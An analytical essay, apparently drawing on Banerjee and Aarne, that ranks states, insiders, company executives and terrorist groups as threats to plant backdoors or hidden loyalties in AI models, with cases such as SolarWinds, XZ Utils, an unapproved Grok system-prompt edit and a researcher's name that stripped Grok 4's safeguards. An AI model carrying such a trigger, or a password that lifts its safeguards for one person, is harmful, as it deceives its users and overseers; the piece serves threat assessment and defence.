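States have repeatedly attacked many victims through one trusted product. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian foreign intelligence hid a backdoor in an update from SolarWinds, an American company that makes network management software. About 18,000 customers received the update. The hackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

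The SolarWinds operation shows that a capable state will compromise a supplier to reach its customers, but a model would have given the attackers less control. Infected copies of the SolarWinds software sent information back to the hackers, who could see who had installed it and choose the most valuable victims. Someone who plants a backdoor in a model usually has to decide in advance how the model will identify a target, and can't correct a wrong choice without another means of access. A model may also fail in an unfamiliar harness or after compression, whereas ordinary malware runs the same instructions every time.

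The comparison also understates the danger. In 2024, after about two years of apparently helpful volunteer work, an unknown attacker put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many versions of Linux. A Microsoft engineer noticed that logins took about half a second too long and traced the delay to the backdoored code. A backdoored model might cause no delay, and an engineer who became suspicious would have to examine billions of numbers instead of code.

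#### What deters a state

Software attacks can also hurt the attacker's own country. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Western governments attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, including some in Russia. Chinese companies would also use a backdoored Chinese model. A narrow trigger would protect them at first, but anyone who discovered it could use it against them.

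China would also risk its exports. According to Fedasiuk, Singapore's national AI programme has chosen Qwen as its foundation, and many developers in poorer countries use Chinese models by default. Chinese companies could lose much of that business if a single backdoor were proven. Poisoning an American company's model would avoid this risk, but Banerjee and Aarne note that discovery would damage diplomatic relations and could bring retaliation.

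A state might accept these losses in a war, so it might have reason to plant a backdoor early and save it for a crisis. But models go out of date quickly, and few important users may still be running this year's model in three years. Banerjee and Aarne also think states have little reason yet to degrade each other's models, because there is no urgent race and AI is not yet central to building weapons. They think AI could plausibly become central to weapons in the near future, and would then expect states to attempt this kind of sabotage.

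Banerjee argues that deterrence needs a credible chance of detection and a credible response. Detection is currently weak, and even when investigators confirm a backdoor, they may not be able to tell which state planted it. Fear of retaliation should therefore restrain noisy attacks on many victims much more than a quiet attack on one.

### Insiders and executives

An insider at an AI company does not have to win users or gain access to their systems, because customers already trust the product and connect it to their work. Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless rate insiders below states, partly because an employee risks dismissal and prosecution. They say that the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, but that courts have not tested whether the main American computer crime law covers an employee who misuses legitimate access.

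Most employees would have a simpler way to profit than altering a model, such as selling trade secrets or a copy of the weights. Someone with a grudge could delete data or leak documents. Altering a model makes more sense for an employee working for a foreign state, which can wait for the results and protect the employee's family or pay for an escape.

An insider can sometimes get the desired effect by editing the system prompt, without training the model. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Hetzscholdt's article, an xAI engineering leader blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. Users could get the model to reveal the change, so an insider who needed to keep it hidden would have more reason to alter the weights.

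In a later essay, Banerjee names the leaders of AI companies, along with states, as the greatest concern. Senior executives can override security controls, explain away unusual access and use versions of the model that do not refuse requests. Their jobs are also likely to be among the last that AI takes over. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen, Enron and the blood-testing company Theranos as examples of what leaders may do when nobody can hold them to account.

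How much an executive could gain depends on how powerful AI becomes. With today's models, an executive who wants more influence can lobby, advertise or openly change the company's policies. Banerjee describes a more tempting possibility, a very capable future model with a password that removes its safeguards for one person. That person could keep using the unrestricted model, for example to find weaknesses in other companies' systems, while everyone else got the safe version.

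Staff are probably the main obstacle to an executive secretly retraining a large model today. The work would normally involve engineers who might refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. As AI agents take over this work, an executive would need fewer people to cooperate, so the risk of exposure would fall while the possible gain rose. Banerjee expects attackers to wait until AI can do most AI research before trying to plant a serious loyalty. Executives therefore seem to be a small risk now, but they could become the largest one.

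### Terrorist groups

Banerjee and Aarne think a terrorist group might want to spread its ideology through a popular model or make American military drones malfunction. Because the group would have little money and limited skill, it would probably have to put harmful text on the web and hope that a developer trained a model on it.

One apparently accidental case suggests that an attacker might be able to weaken a model's safeguards by posting text that its developer later trains on. Banerjee reports that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had posted many jailbreaks on X. After xAI trained Grok 4 on posts from X, a short prompt containing the researcher's name was enough to remove its safeguards. Banerjee knows of no evidence that the researcher intended this. Grok can also search X during a conversation, so its training may not be the whole explanation.

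A much larger effort has achieved less. Russia's Pravda network has published millions of articles on about 150 websites, in a form that suits programs collecting text for AI companies. A terrorist group could hardly publish on that scale, yet Banerjee found no good evidence that the network's articles had changed any model's training. In one preliminary study, only 5% of chatbot answers repeated the disinformation. Chatbots rarely cited Pravda sites, and did so almost only when answering narrow questions with few reliable sources, which suggests that they had found the sites by searching the web.

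Drones are harder still, since public web text is a poor way to teach a drone's vision system to ignore a particular marking. A group would need access to the manufacturer's training data or software, and with that access it would have simpler ways to cause damage. Terrorist groups also usually want publicity, and a backdoor produces little unless someone discovers it.

Retaliation may not deter a group already at war with the United States, so the main barrier is practical. AI agents could supply some of the missing technical skill, but they can't make an army adopt a terrorist group's model. "Moderately likely" therefore seems too high a rating for terrorists, at least for anything beyond crude poisoning of public text.
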